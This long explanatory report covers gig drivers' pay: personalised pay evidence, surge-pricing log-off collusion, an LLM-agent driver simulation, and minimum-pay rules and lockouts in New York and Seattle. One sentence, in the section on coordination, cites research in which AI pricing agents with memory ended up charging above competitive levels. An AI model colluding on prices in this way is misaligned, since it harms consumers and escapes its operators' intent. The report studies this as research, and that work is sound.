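If a trip earns a company $20 and raising pay by 1 per cent brings in 4 per cent more work, the most profitable pay is $16. If the same raise brings in 2 per cent more work, the most profitable pay is $13.33. The more strongly workers respond to pay, the closer the most profitable pay gets to $20. A company that can pay two groups differently will pay less to the group whose work increases less when pay rises, even if both do the work equally well.

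Caldwell and Oehlsen estimated how readily drivers switch between platforms by offering random samples of male and female Uber drivers 25 to 39 per cent higher hourly earnings for a week. Like Chen, Ding and colleagues, they looked separately at drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft. Only the other drivers could move hours from Lyft to Uber, so the difference between the two groups' responses measures switching.

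Suppose a driver works 93 hours on Uber and 7 on Lyft over some weeks. Uber raises pay by 10 per cent, and the driver's Uber hours rise by 8 per cent, or about 7.4 hours. Drivers who cannot use Lyft increase their total hours by 5 per cent. If this driver's total also rises by 5 per cent, or 5 hours, the other 2.4 hours must have come from Lyft. The driver's Lyft hours therefore fall by about 35 per cent, which gives a switching elasticity of about 3.5.

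The real estimates averaged between two and four, with no significant difference between men and women. They are not very precise. In the example, if Uber hours rose by 7 per cent instead of 8, the result would fall to about 2.2. The comparison also relies partly on experiments in different cities, although data from a large bonus promotion gave similar results. Oehlsen had worked for Uber, and Caldwell used its data under an agreement between the company and her university.

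Caldwell and Oehlsen conclude that even a gig platform with monopsony power would have no reason to pay men and women differently, but their data suggest it might have a small one. In a market where Uber had little competition, a 10 per cent rise in pay led women to work 7 per cent more hours and men only 3 per cent more. If both groups also had a switching elasticity of 3, the most profitable pay on a $20 trip would be about $15.75 for women and $15.35 for men. But in the larger Uber experiment on guaranteed fares, Chen, Ding and colleagues found that men responded more than women, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain.

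These averages provide little information about personalised pay, which companies can set without grouping workers. Two women of the same age may have very different reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept. Caldwell and Oehlsen's formula also assumes that a company must raise everyone's pay in a group to attract one more worker from it, which would not be necessary with personalised offers.

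### Comparing phones

The simplest test is to compare the offers two drivers get in the same place at the same time. Michigan Public (2023) reported that two brothers who drove for Uber opened the app in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. Drivers have since repeated this comparison on both Uber and Lyft, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Uber’s black box fare system*.

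Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* describes a more systematic comparison, in which the news organisation More Perfect Union and The Rideshare Guy recorded the offers seven drivers received in West Hollywood.

| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Rides offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Rides on which the offers differed | 29 | 31 |
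| Average gap when they differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

The test shows that drivers in the same place can receive different offers for the same ride, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Phones on one table can report slightly different positions, which changes the estimated drive to the pickup, and offers may arrive a few seconds apart. Either could produce a gap of 12 cents. The gap on Uber widened from 7 cents with two drivers to 15 cents with larger groups, but the gap between the highest and lowest offers tends to grow as drivers are added, even when the differences are random. On 17 of the 46 Uber rides, all the drivers were offered the same amount, which would be odd if each had a personal rate.

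The Lyft result is harder to dismiss. A $1.54 difference is more than 8 per cent of an $18 trip, and almost every ride showed a difference. Some of the difference could still come from a bonus that only some drivers had. Gardner's article gives no tally for each driver, which would help because a personal rate would keep favouring the same drivers, while random errors would favour different drivers on different rides.

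Sergio Avedian of The Rideshare Guy argued that even a penny matters across the 2.7 billion trips Uber completes each quarter. That would come to $27 million a quarter, about 0.1% of the $24 billion that drivers and couriers earn. If a 12-cent gap in pay is typical at Uber, personalisation would be a small part of the fall in pay that drivers complain about.

Uber has twice denied personalizing drivers' pay. In 2021 it told Worker Info Exchange that claims of "variable pricing based on user-profiling" were "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". After Dubal's article drew attention in 2023, a spokesperson said "Uber does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and that the company does not consider acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history when it calculates fares (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). Drivers of electric cars, however, get an extra $1 a ride.

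The 2023 denial is specific enough to be proved wrong, which gives it some weight, but it covers only fares. Uber has offered drivers different bonuses for the same work in the experiments on labour supply, though it chose those drivers at random. The company could also keep a promise about fares while using personal data to decide which driver sees a trip. Uber drivers in Europe have taken the dispute to court, claiming that the company's pay-setting system breaches privacy law, as Booth (2026) reported in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

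### What trip records can show

Kala (2026), an economist at the University of California, Irvine, looked for personalised pay among Uber drivers around the 2022 change to upfront offers. Uber switched markets at different times, so Kala could use difference-in-differences to compare markets that had switched with those that had not.

Earnings per trip fell after the switch, and pay varied more between drivers. Earnings fell more for drivers who rejected fewer offers, as the example of Ana and Ben would suggest if the software learned who would work for less. Drivers also waited less between trips and passengers paid lower fares, which fits the possibility that personalised pay creates work. ProMarket's Jyotsana Kala notes that the International Center for Law & Economics gave her a grant to research the subject.

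The same pattern could arise without personalised pay. Suppose Uber's new software shows every driver the same mix of offers, in which half of otherwise similar trips pay $10 and half pay $14. A driver who accepts everything averages $12 a trip, while one who refuses the $10 trips averages $14. Under the old system, drivers could not see a trip's pay before accepting it, and the published rate would have paid the same for both kinds of trip, so refusing would have gained them nothing. Choosy drivers would therefore start to earn more per trip when upfront offers arrived, even if the software used no information about them. If Uber's 2023 denial is accurate, something like this must account for the gap.

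The Oxford audit of British drivers found that those whose hourly pay rose had accepted a slightly larger share of offers. This need not contradict Kala, because accepting more trips can lower average pay per trip while shortening the waits between trips.

### Predicting what each driver will accept

Personalised pay also requires software that can predict a particular driver's choices. Mai, Gao and Cats (2025), in *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks*, built a model that estimates the probability that a driver will refuse a request. It gives each feature of the request a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Five neural networks each generate weights from the details of the driver and the request, and the model averages their results. An extra dollar can therefore count differently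 for different drivers and requests, whereas an ordinary model uses the same weights for everyone.

In one comparison, two drivers received the same request, with a fare of 8 and a 15-minute drive to the pickup. One was 40 and had already earned 450, and the other was 20 and had earned 50. The model correctly predicted that both would refuse. It also predicted that raising the fare would change the younger driver's mind faster. Mai and colleagues suggest that such results could help companies design fares for individual drivers.

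The model predicted about 80 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for a standard statistical method. One answer was much more common in the data, so always guessing it would also have scored well. A fairer measure is how often the model gives a refused request a higher predicted chance of refusal than an accepted one. It did so 72 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the standard method and 50 per cent for random guessing.

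The data came from a survey about hypothetical requests, so the study shows what is technically possible, not what any platform does. A platform with years of real decisions by each driver could probably do better. A company can also choose not to tailor pay to each worker, as with DiDi's bonus formula, which deliberately ignores the individual driver.

### The data that would settle it

Researchers lack a record of every offer, including the ones drivers refused. With it, they could find trips that the software offered to several drivers within a few seconds and compare the pay offered, allowing for pickup distance and bonuses. Drivers could supply some of this data by recording their screens, but only platforms have all of it.

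Drivers could also run a better experiment than the one in West Hollywood. Organisers could choose half of a group at random to refuse most offers for a month while the others accepted most of them, and then compare the offers on their phones side by side. If the drivers who had refused saw higher sums for the same rides, their history would have to be the cause. Those drivers would lose a good deal of income during the test.

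A regulator with access to the software could test for pay differences without anyone losing money. It could submit the same trip to the pay calculation repeatedly, changing only the driver's account, and see whether the offer differed. It would need to test bonuses and the matching of drivers to trips in the same way, since a platform could personalise either one without personalising the fare calculation.

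### Bills against personalised pay

Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills on AI and pay in 2025, and those in New York and Maryland followed in 2026, according to the National Law Review. No state had passed one of these bills when the CHRO Association's *States throw spotlight on use of AI for compensation decisions* reviewed them.

Colorado came closest to a ban in May 2026, when its legislature passed House Bill 26-1210. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the bill would have banned companies from setting an individual's price or wage with software that analyses "surveillance data", meaning observed or inferred data about people's personal characteristics, online behaviour or bodies. The full text of *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) covers contractors as well as employees, and its definition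 of a wage includes bonuses and job assignments that directly affect earnings. The bill would therefore have covered the parts of a driver's pay that Uber's denial leaves out.

The bill would still have let a company pay people differently based on seniority or data directly related to their tasks, including performance, if the company explained in plain language what data it used and how. A platform might have argued that a driver's acceptance rate is performance data. If a court had agreed, the bill would have permitted the kind of personalised pay that Dubal most objects to, though the platform would have had to tell drivers about it.

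Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June, objecting that it covered "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish companies for lower prices as well as higher ones (Route Fifty, *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made a similar case in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026). The bill applies only where the software is more than an "incidental factor", which partly answers the first objection. On the second, EPIC, a privacy group that had testified for the bill, points to the bill's long list of exemptions for discounts in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026). Neither of Polis's arguments has much to do with drivers' pay. Javier Mabrey, one of the sponsors, promised to bring the bill back in the next session, according to Common Dreams.

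Elsewhere the proposals have moved less, and some would not cover most gig workers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Wages* (2026) describes a bill that concerns the wage of "an employee" and went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026. A New York bill would stop employers from combining a pay algorithm with personal or behavioural data, and BillTrack50's *NY S09132* (2026) lists it as still in committee. California enacted four laws on AI at work in September 2026, but Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes rules on discipline, dismissal, layoff notices and surveillance, and none on setting pay.

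Shoppers have gained more legal protection than gig workers. Maryland became the first state to ban the use of personal data to set individual prices, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. New Jersey followed in July 2026 with a ban covering groceries and other essential goods, as Vimal (2026) reported in *New Jersey targets surveillance pricing with new law*. The New Jersey ban does not stop a delivery platform from using a courier's data to work out the lowest pay the courier would accept.

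## What happens when drivers know the pricing rule?

The EU directive, like Colorado's vetoed bill, includes a duty to disclose. It requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions. One argument against such duties is that drivers who understand a pay rule will exploit it. Drivers have exploited surge pricing, but they did so without any official explanation of the formula.

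### Logging off together

Surge software counts only drivers who are logged in, so it cannot distinguish a driver who has gone home from one waiting in the airport car park with the app closed. If enough drivers log off at a busy moment, the count falls and the price rises. They can then log back in and take the higher fare.

In May 2019 a local television station, WJLA (ABC7 News), reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were turning off their apps together to raise surge prices. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) recounts one driver's explanation that they knew when the planes landed and all turned their apps off five minutes before. The driver said the resulting surges were $10, $12 and sometimes $19, according to ABC7 News. Lyft said that drivers who tampered with surge pricing could lose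 their accounts. A month later, Salon (2019) reported that drivers from across the country had described similar schemes.

*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes forum posts from as early as 2015 in which drivers urged each other to stay offline until prices surged. One driver in Los Angeles proposed that drivers take turns holding up a sign at the airport entrance. Many couriers at DoorDash, an American meal-delivery company, reportedly used a similar tactic without logging off, refusing each job until it paid at least $7.

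To raise prices by logging off, drivers needed to know only that fewer cars meant higher prices. Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, notes that platforms keep the exact mechanism secret but that the general principle is well known. Keeping the formula secret therefore gave platforms little protection against log-offs.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, looked for the same behaviour elsewhere. In June 2019 they recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. In the evenings at Reagan National, the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back while the ordinary fare stayed constant, and the jumps seemed unrelated to the number of seats on arriving planes. The researchers then searched the other routes and found equally large and frequent jumps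 at six more locations, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two parts of New York.

Schröder and colleagues consider log-offs a likely explanation at those six places, but price data do not show how many drivers were online or why. Software can also produce cycles without any strategy by drivers. Yu and colleagues cite research in which a rule that switches between one high price and one low price makes the supply of drivers rise and fall in this way.

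### When logging off pays

Schröder and colleagues explain the incentive with a game between two drivers who share, on average, between one and two customers. The fare rises as drivers log off:

fare = base fare + maximum surge × (customers − drivers online) / customers

A driver who has logged off can return and accept a customer before the software lowers the price again. The table gives each driver's average earnings for an invented case with a base fare of $20 and a maximum surge of $15.

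| Average customers | Both stay online | One logs off: driver still online | One logs off: driver who left | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $22.50 | $4.50 | $21.00 |
| 1.5 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $26.25 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $26.67 | $21.33 | $31.50 |

With 1.2 customers, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so the scheme to log off together collapses even though both would gain from it. With 1.5, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Drivers who wait in the same car park every evening are well placed to build that trust. With 1.8, each driver does better by logging off whatever the other does, so they don't need to coordinate.

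The table assumes that customers accept any fare. If higher fares put customers off, a driver who logs off risks getting no trip, so logging off is profitable in fewer situations. Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023), in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, find that log-offs are more likely where customers are moderately sensitive to waiting. They also find that the platform sometimes profits from log-offs, because customers keep requesting rides at the higher price. A platform may therefore have little reason to stop the practice.

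Schröder and colleagues judge a cap on surge ineffective. After the news reports, Uber limited the surge at Reagan National, but the evening jumps continued, now all reaching the same height. If customers are very sensitive to price, a cap could even encourage drivers to log off, since a small surge drives fewer customers away. The researchers instead suggest more shared rides and better public transport, which would leave fewer customers without an alternative.

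### Why drivers can lose as a group

In the two-driver game, drivers who log off together earn more in total. Yu and colleagues find that drivers who do this can earn less when drivers and riders keep arriving and the software can change the price only gradually.

The main example has no units, but it is easier to follow in dollars and minutes. One driver and five potential riders arrive in an area each minute. The riders value a trip at between $0 and $10, on top of a base payment that covers the driver's costs. At a price of $8, one rider in five requests a trip, which is just enough to occupy the arriving drivers, so the price could stay there indefinitely.

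Now suppose all drivers log off whenever the price falls to $3 and return when it reaches $9, and the price moves by $1 a minute. The price climbs for six minutes while nobody is driving, then falls for six minutes while the drivers who have gathered take trips. Twelve drivers arrive in each cycle and twelve get a trip, the same as under a steady price. But riders request seven times as many trips a minute at $3 as at $9, so most drivers get a trip after the price has dropped. The average trip pays about $5.25 instead of $8.

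No driver can do better by abandoning the scheme while the others follow it. A driver who logs in early, while the others are offline, covers the whole area and faces long pickups. A driver who logs off early, as the price falls, waits through the next climb, and the higher fare doesn't make up for the lost time. Yu and colleagues prove that in areas with enough drivers and riders, every self-sustaining cycle of this kind leaves drivers worse off in total. Riders who get a car may pay less on average, but for half of each cycle nobody can get one at any price.

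The two models differ mainly in how many drivers can take a fare before the price drops. A planeload of passengers may be enough for every driver in the car park to collect the surge, as the Reagan National driver claimed. In a city centre with a steady flow of riders, the returning drivers push the price down. Neither study includes earnings records from drivers who took part, so they can't establish which case is more common.

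### Removing the gain

Yu and colleagues propose a price floor, which stops the price from falling so far that drivers log off to wait for the next peak. Their rule of thumb is to set the floor at the price where demand is twice its ordinary level. In the example, that is $6, at which two riders a minute request a trip instead of one. But low prices help to use up a surplus of drivers, so a floor slows the market's recovery when too many drivers turn up.

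A bonus works by making drivers' total earnings rise with the number who are available. If ten drivers earn $200 between them when all are logged in and $240 when they trigger a surge by logging off, a bonus of slightly more than $4 each for being available removes the gain. Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023), in *Hiding in plain sight*, find that such a bonus often performs almost as well as the most profitable pricing policy. In their model, log-offs do the most damage where potential demand is large and few drivers are nearby. They advise platforms to design prices as if every driver might collude, because this costs little if drivers don't, while ignoring widespread collusion can be expensive.

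Tripathy and colleagues note that a bonus costs the platform money, whereas a freeze period has no direct cost. Under a freeze, a driver who logs off cannot return for a set time. The drivers at Reagan National were reportedly offline for only a minute or two, so a long enough freeze would make them miss the surge they had caused. It would also burden drivers by keeping out those who had logged off to use the toilet.

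All three remedies come from mathematical models in which drivers already understand how prices respond to their actions. The remedies change the pricing rule so that drivers can know it without causing harm, much as Garg and Nazerzadeh tried to remove the reason for refusing short trips under multiplied fares. If such a remedy works, the platform no longer needs to keep the rule secret to prevent log-offs.

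### A test of disclosure with AI drivers

Those models assume that drivers already know the rules, so they cannot show what changes when a platform explains them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates a ride-hailing market with and without an explanation. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, makes each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximise that driver's net income. Wang and Fielbaum intended it to represent an assistant to which a driver might give the platform's rules, rather than a human driver.

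The experiment concerned repositioning, in which the platform pays idle drivers to move to another zone. A payment always exceeded the cost of the drive but was less than a driver would earn by carrying a passenger the same distance. The researchers compared two policies:

- The reactive policy counts the requests that each zone has recently lost for want of a driver. It offers to pay one idle driver per lost request to go there, keeping total travel as short as possible.
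- The forecast-based policy predicts requests over the next half hour. It makes an offer only if the commission it expects from moving a driver exceeds the payment.

In every run, the agents could see fares, recent requests, idle drivers and their own recent history. In half of the cases, they also received six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules. Wang and Fielbaum matched the explanation to the level of detail in the EU directive, so it gave the main parameters, their relative importance and the effect of a driver's own behaviour, but no formulas. The agents answered every question correctly on a comprehension test of the text.

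The first setting had ten drivers and three zones in a line, from a residential area to a business district. Most passengers travelled towards the business district in the morning and back in the evening. Wang and Fielbaum tried two language models under both policies, and disclosure raised drivers' income and the share of requests served in all four cases. The platform's profit rose in three cases and fell in one, under the reactive policy.

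The second setting was Manhattan, with 29 zones, 500 drivers and 52,461 requests sampled from taxi records for a Wednesday in March 2016. The researchers used only the cheaper language model there. The table shows what changed when they disclosed the rules.

| Manhattan, per day | Reactive policy | Forecast-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repositioning offers declined | From 78% to 25% | From 81% to 27% |
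| Payments for repositioning | Up $3,430 | Up $620 |
| Platform's commission on fares | Down $1,990 | Up $950 |
| Platform's profit | Down 3.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Average driver's net income | Down $2.80 | Up $4.70 |

The reactive policy lost money once its rules were disclosed because the agents followed its instructions more closely. When they had not seen the rules, the agents declined most offers and often drove off on their own. About 930 times a day, they went where the platform had been trying to pay a driver to go, so it got much of its repositioning free. The disclosed text explained that an offer always paid more than the drive cost, which probably helped persuade the agents to accept.

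Many of the extra payments were wasted. Almost half came after 8 p.m., when the reactive policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak. By the time the drivers arrived, few new customers were asking for rides. Drivers also could not pick up passengers while making a paid move, so they lost slightly more in fares than they gained in payments. The forecast-based policy risked little because it made fewer offers, and only where the forecast predicted a return.

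Secrecy was therefore worth 3.7 per cent of profit to a platform with the reactive policy. But a platform that switched to the forecast-based policy and published its rules would have earned about 2 per cent more than one that kept the reactive policy secret. This is evidence against using secrecy to protect repositioning payments. It does not settle whether disclosure would encourage log-offs, because the agents read that fares rise when a zone has fewer drivers but had no way to go offline. The simulation also could not show the main risk of pushing prices up, because passengers never refused a fare.

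### Who gains from an AI assistant

Wang and Fielbaum also simulated Manhattan with AI agents for only some of the drivers. The others complied with the platform, accepting every request and offer and moving only when asked. The next table shows average daily income when 100 of the 500 drivers used AI and the rules were public. The figures in brackets show the change from a market in which all 500 drivers complied.

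| | Reactive policy | Forecast-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with AI | $602 (+$7) | $616 (+$90) |
| Other drivers | $587 (−$3) | $521 (+$3) |

Under the reactive policy, the platform already sends so many drivers to busy zones that an AI-assisted driver who goes there mostly picks up passengers someone else would have carried. Each move a driver made without being asked added at most 0.27 trips to the market's total. With 250 AI-assisted drivers, the other drivers lost about $6.50 a day each.

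The forecast-based policy makes few offers, so drivers who wait for instructions can sit in quiet zones while passengers elsewhere go without a car. An AI-assisted driver who leaves a quiet zone can serve one of those passengers without taking a fare from another driver. Each move that drivers made without being asked added between 0.82 and 1.40 trips. The AI-assisted drivers gained a good deal without leaving the others worse off.

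Compared with full compliance under the same policy, the forecast-based result is a win for drivers, the platform and passengers, as Wang and Fielbaum say. But the other drivers earned $66 a day less than their counterparts under the reactive policy. When all 500 drivers used AI and knew the rules, the forecast-based policy gave the platform 6.1 per cent more profit and drivers 2.6 per cent less income than the reactive one. The $90 advantage also comes partly from an unrealistic comparison, since real drivers do not wait for hours in an empty zone for instructions.

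The advantage shrinks as more drivers use AI, from about $90 a day under the forecast-based policy to between $51 and $56 when everyone does. Drivers who rely on the same language model may also make the same choice at the same time. At 8 p.m. in the simulation, disclosure roughly doubled a measure of how similarly drivers in the same zone moved. This did not hurt the forecast-based policy, but its effect on the reactive policy is unclear.

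Coordination matters more for log-offs, which work only if many drivers act together. The agents had no memory between decisions, so they could not learn to cooperate over many evenings. Wang and Fielbaum cite research in which AI agents that set prices and kept notes between rounds ended up charging above competitive levels. A fairer test of the argument for secrecy would give the agents a memory and a way to log off.

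### AI assistants on the road

Published accounts of drivers using AI mostly describe it as a planning aid. The best-known tools come from the platforms. According to OpenAI, Uber Assistant uses earnings trends and heat maps to suggest where and when to drive. Lyft has a similar Earnings Assistant. According to AIM Research's *Lyft's New AI Feature Could Transform the Future of Gig Work*, some drivers also use ChatGPT or Meta AI to find local events that Lyft's tool misses.

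The simulated agents had no goal except the driver's income, but a platform that provides an assistant also wants cars spread across the city. The best place for one more car is not always where that driver would earn most. The Rideshare Guy warns drivers that relying too heavily on Uber's "where to drive" suggestions can reduce their profit, though this is advice rather than a measured result.

Independent assistants have less data. Mystro's *How to best use AI as a gig driver*, from a company that sells an app to drivers, recommends giving a chatbot the trip history that platforms let drivers download. That history usually leaves out declined offers, so the chatbot can show which hours and districts paid best but not whether the driver was right to turn a job down.

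## Do legal pay minimums and company guarantees work?

An AI assistant can help a driver choose among a platform's offers, but it cannot raise them. Several American cities have tried to raise pay by setting legal minimums, and Lyft has tried by promising to limit its share of the fare.

### New York's formula for ride-hailing

New York City has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft trips since February 2019. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) starts with the cost of driving a mile and a wage for each minute. It then divides both by utilisation, which it counts more strictly than the platforms do, as the share of drivers' logged-in time or distance with a passenger on board:

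minimum pay = (mile rate × miles) / distance utilisation + (minute rate × minutes) / time utilisation

Dividing by the utilisation rate compensates drivers for the time they spend waiting between trips. If drivers have passengers for half of their logged-in time, they need two hours to complete one hour of paid driving, so the rate for that hour has to double. A base of $10 becomes $20 at 50 per cent utilisation and $17.24 at 58 per cent.

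Since 1 March 2026, the minimum for an ordinary car has been $1.283 a mile plus $0.681 a minute, according to TLC's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). These rates have already been divided by the utilization rate, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes must pay at least $30.05. Multiplying the per-minute rate by the utilization rate gives a wage of about $21.78 for each logged-in hour. The per-mile rate covers the cost of the car.

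The size of the mileage payment depends on estimates that the companies dispute. The *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) compares TLC's study, based partly on a survey of drivers, with one that Uber funded. The two studies give similar estimates for fuel and insurance, but TLC's puts the cost of buying a car at 28 cents a mile and Uber's at 14. After the companies objected that old cars keep some resale value, TLC lowered its overall rate from 87.1 to 85 cents a mile.

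The city also wanted the formula to make platforms recruit fewer drivers and keep existing ones busier, partly by combining passengers into shared rides. TLC expected this to work because low utilisation raised the minimum, but the companies kept signing up drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95 per cent.

### How lockouts lowered the minimum

Until 2025, TLC recalculated utilisation every January for the two companies together. The formula used 58 per cent if the previous year's figure was at least 53 per cent, and the actual figure if it was lower. A drop from 53 to 52.9 per cent would therefore raise the result for a $10 base from $17.24 to $18.90, an increase of almost 10 per cent.

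Suppose drivers log in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520 of them. Utilisation is 52 per cent, so next year's $10 base would become $19.23. If the platforms prevent drivers from logging in for 19 of the idle hours, utilisation rises just above 53 per cent and the base becomes $17.24. Cutting logged-in time by about 2 per cent therefore avoids an 11.5 per cent rise in the minimum. The drivers may still be waiting in the same streets during those 19 hours, but that time is no longer part of the calculation.

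Lockouts exploit a weakness similar to the one behind the log-offs at Reagan National Airport, because the city's formula counts only logged-in drivers and the platform controls who is logged in.

Uber began locking New York drivers out of its app in May 2024, and some said their pay had fallen by as much as 50 per cent (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay*, 2024). At the end of July, the city dropped a threat of new pay rules after Uber and Lyft agreed to limit lockouts (Bloomberg Law, *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts*, 2024). Uber was still locking drivers out five weeks later (Documented, *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*, 2024).

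Only the driver and the company can see a lockout, so Bloomberg's reporters set up a WhatsApp number where drivers could send screenshots. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts* reports that they collected more than 7,300 screenshots in three weeks from nearly 900 drivers, about 1 per cent of those registered in the city. The screenshots showed lockouts at almost every hour of the day. On 109 occasions, Uber had locked drivers out during periods when it had guaranteed them access.

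An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg "We agree that lockouts are horrible", but said the rule left the company to choose between restricting access when demand was low and removing drivers altogether. Bloomberg's reporters compared the screenshots with surge prices they had recorded at 83 addresses every ten minutes, and found more than 430 lockouts near a surge zone. Uber's explanation doesn't fit those cases well, because surge is supposed to mean that drivers are scarce. The price rose afterwards in nearly half of them, but surge prices change constantly, so this is weak evidence that the lockouts caused the rise. The drivers were volunteers, so the screenshots cannot show how often a typical driver lost access.

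Uber stopped the lockouts in early September 2024, and Lyft stopped later. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether the two companies had illegally coordinated to limit pay.

### The city's response

In June 2025 the TLC changed the formula, fixing utilisation at 53.3 per cent for time and 68.5 per cent for distance, based on the twelve months before the lockouts. It now changes these figures only through public rule-making. A company must also give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

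Lockouts no longer lower the next year's minimum automatically, but the new formula also gives platforms less reason to keep drivers busy. If utilisation fell to 45 per cent, the wage part of the minimum would be worth about $18.39 per logged-in hour instead of $21.78 until the city passed another rule. The access rules still let a company shut drivers out for a day with enough notice, and they require no notice if the company decides that a driver has refused too many trips.

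The change also shifted minimum pay from faster trips to slower ones. According to TLC's *Driver Pay Rates*, the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 in August 2025, and the minimum per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659. Trips that average more than about 19 miles an hour, such as those mostly on motorways, therefore have a lower minimum than before.

The first results are modest. TLC's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) puts drivers' median gross earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week over the previous year, similar to earlier years apart from a small recent rise. These figures cannot show hourly pay because they do not include hours worked. Lyft had warned that the changes would raise prices and reduce demand, but Uber and Lyft trips were 4.9 per cent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier.

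New York also limits the number of cars, and in recent years has issued new licences almost only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. This makes it harder for new drivers to erode the pay gains, as they did after Uber raised fares in other American cities.

### What lockouts do in a simulation

A simulation can compare the same pay minimum with and without lockouts, which a city cannot easily do. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) modelled two competing platforms in Amsterdam with 2,000 potential riders and 200 potential drivers. Each simulated day, riders chose between the platforms and public transport, and drivers chose between driving and another job that paid €12 an hour. The platforms took 20 per cent of each fare and adjusted their fares every 50 days.

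If a driver earned less than the hourly minimum from trips, the platform paid the difference. In the version with lockouts, each platform kept only one driver for every ten riders and chose those who had worked most often. The table shows the results after 2,000 days with a minimum of €12, equal to what drivers could earn elsewhere.

| | No minimum | €12 minimum, no lockouts | €12 minimum with lockouts |
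|---|---|---|---|
| Active drivers | 85 | 166 | 65 |
| Average driver income per hour | €12.50 | €12.20 | €14.20 |
| Riders | 866 | 1,322 | 630 |
| Average wait | 3.5 min | 2.4 min | 3.9 min |
| Platform's daily profit | €222 | −€620 | −€29 |

Without lockouts, the guarantee attracted nearly twice as many drivers. There were so few trips per driver that 82 per cent needed a top-up, and most of the benefit went to riders through shorter waits. With lockouts, there were fewer drivers and they earned more, but their combined income (the number of drivers multiplied by their average income) was about €920 an hour, compared with €1,060 when there was no minimum.

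A minimum set 20 per cent above the outside wage cost each platform €2,400 a day without lockouts and €172 a day with them. One set 20 per cent below it did not raise drivers' average income.

Ghasemi and colleagues call lockouts inevitable under a minimum wage, but their model cannot show that. It assumes that platforms cannot reduce their commission and must top up pay for every idle hour. New York's rule instead sets pay per trip, and platforms gained from lockouts mainly because of the yearly recalculation, which the city could remove. The model also understates the harm of losing access, because it assumes a locked-out driver can take the €12 job. A New York driver still paying for a car may not have that option.

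### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

Seattle introduced a pay minimum for app-based deliveries on 13 January 2024. For each job, the platform had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that was more. Paid time starts when the worker accepts the job, so waiting for an offer is unpaid. The city set the per-minute rate above its ordinary minimum wage to make up for this, but the rate does not rise if waits get longer.

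*Delivering Higher Pay* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) measured the effect of Seattle's pay minimum using trip records from the driver app Gridwise. It compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with couriers who had worked elsewhere in Washington State, following both groups from August 2023 to July 2024. Average base pay per delivery doubled in Seattle and stayed constant in the rest of the state.

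Tips fell immediately, offsetting more than a third of the increase. Before the law, tips made up more than half of pay per delivery on the main platforms. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and some apps stopped customers from tipping at checkout. On Uber Eats, customers could add a tip only after the delivery.

From the second month, couriers who had been highly active also completed fewer deliveries, and An and colleagues found no gain in their monthly earnings. For example, if a delivery used to pay $5 plus a $6 tip, and the base pay doubles while the tip falls by $2, the delivery pays $14 instead of $11. A courier who used to make 100 deliveries a month would still earn about $1,100 by making 79.

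The study found no sign that the couriers spent fewer hours on the apps, though that estimate is imprecise. They waited longer between deliveries and drove further to reach the next one. Less active couriers did not lose deliveries, but they made so few that their monthly gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

An and colleagues attribute the result to free entry, the same process that eroded hourly earnings after Uber raised its fares. New couriers did make up a growing share of Seattle's activity after the law.

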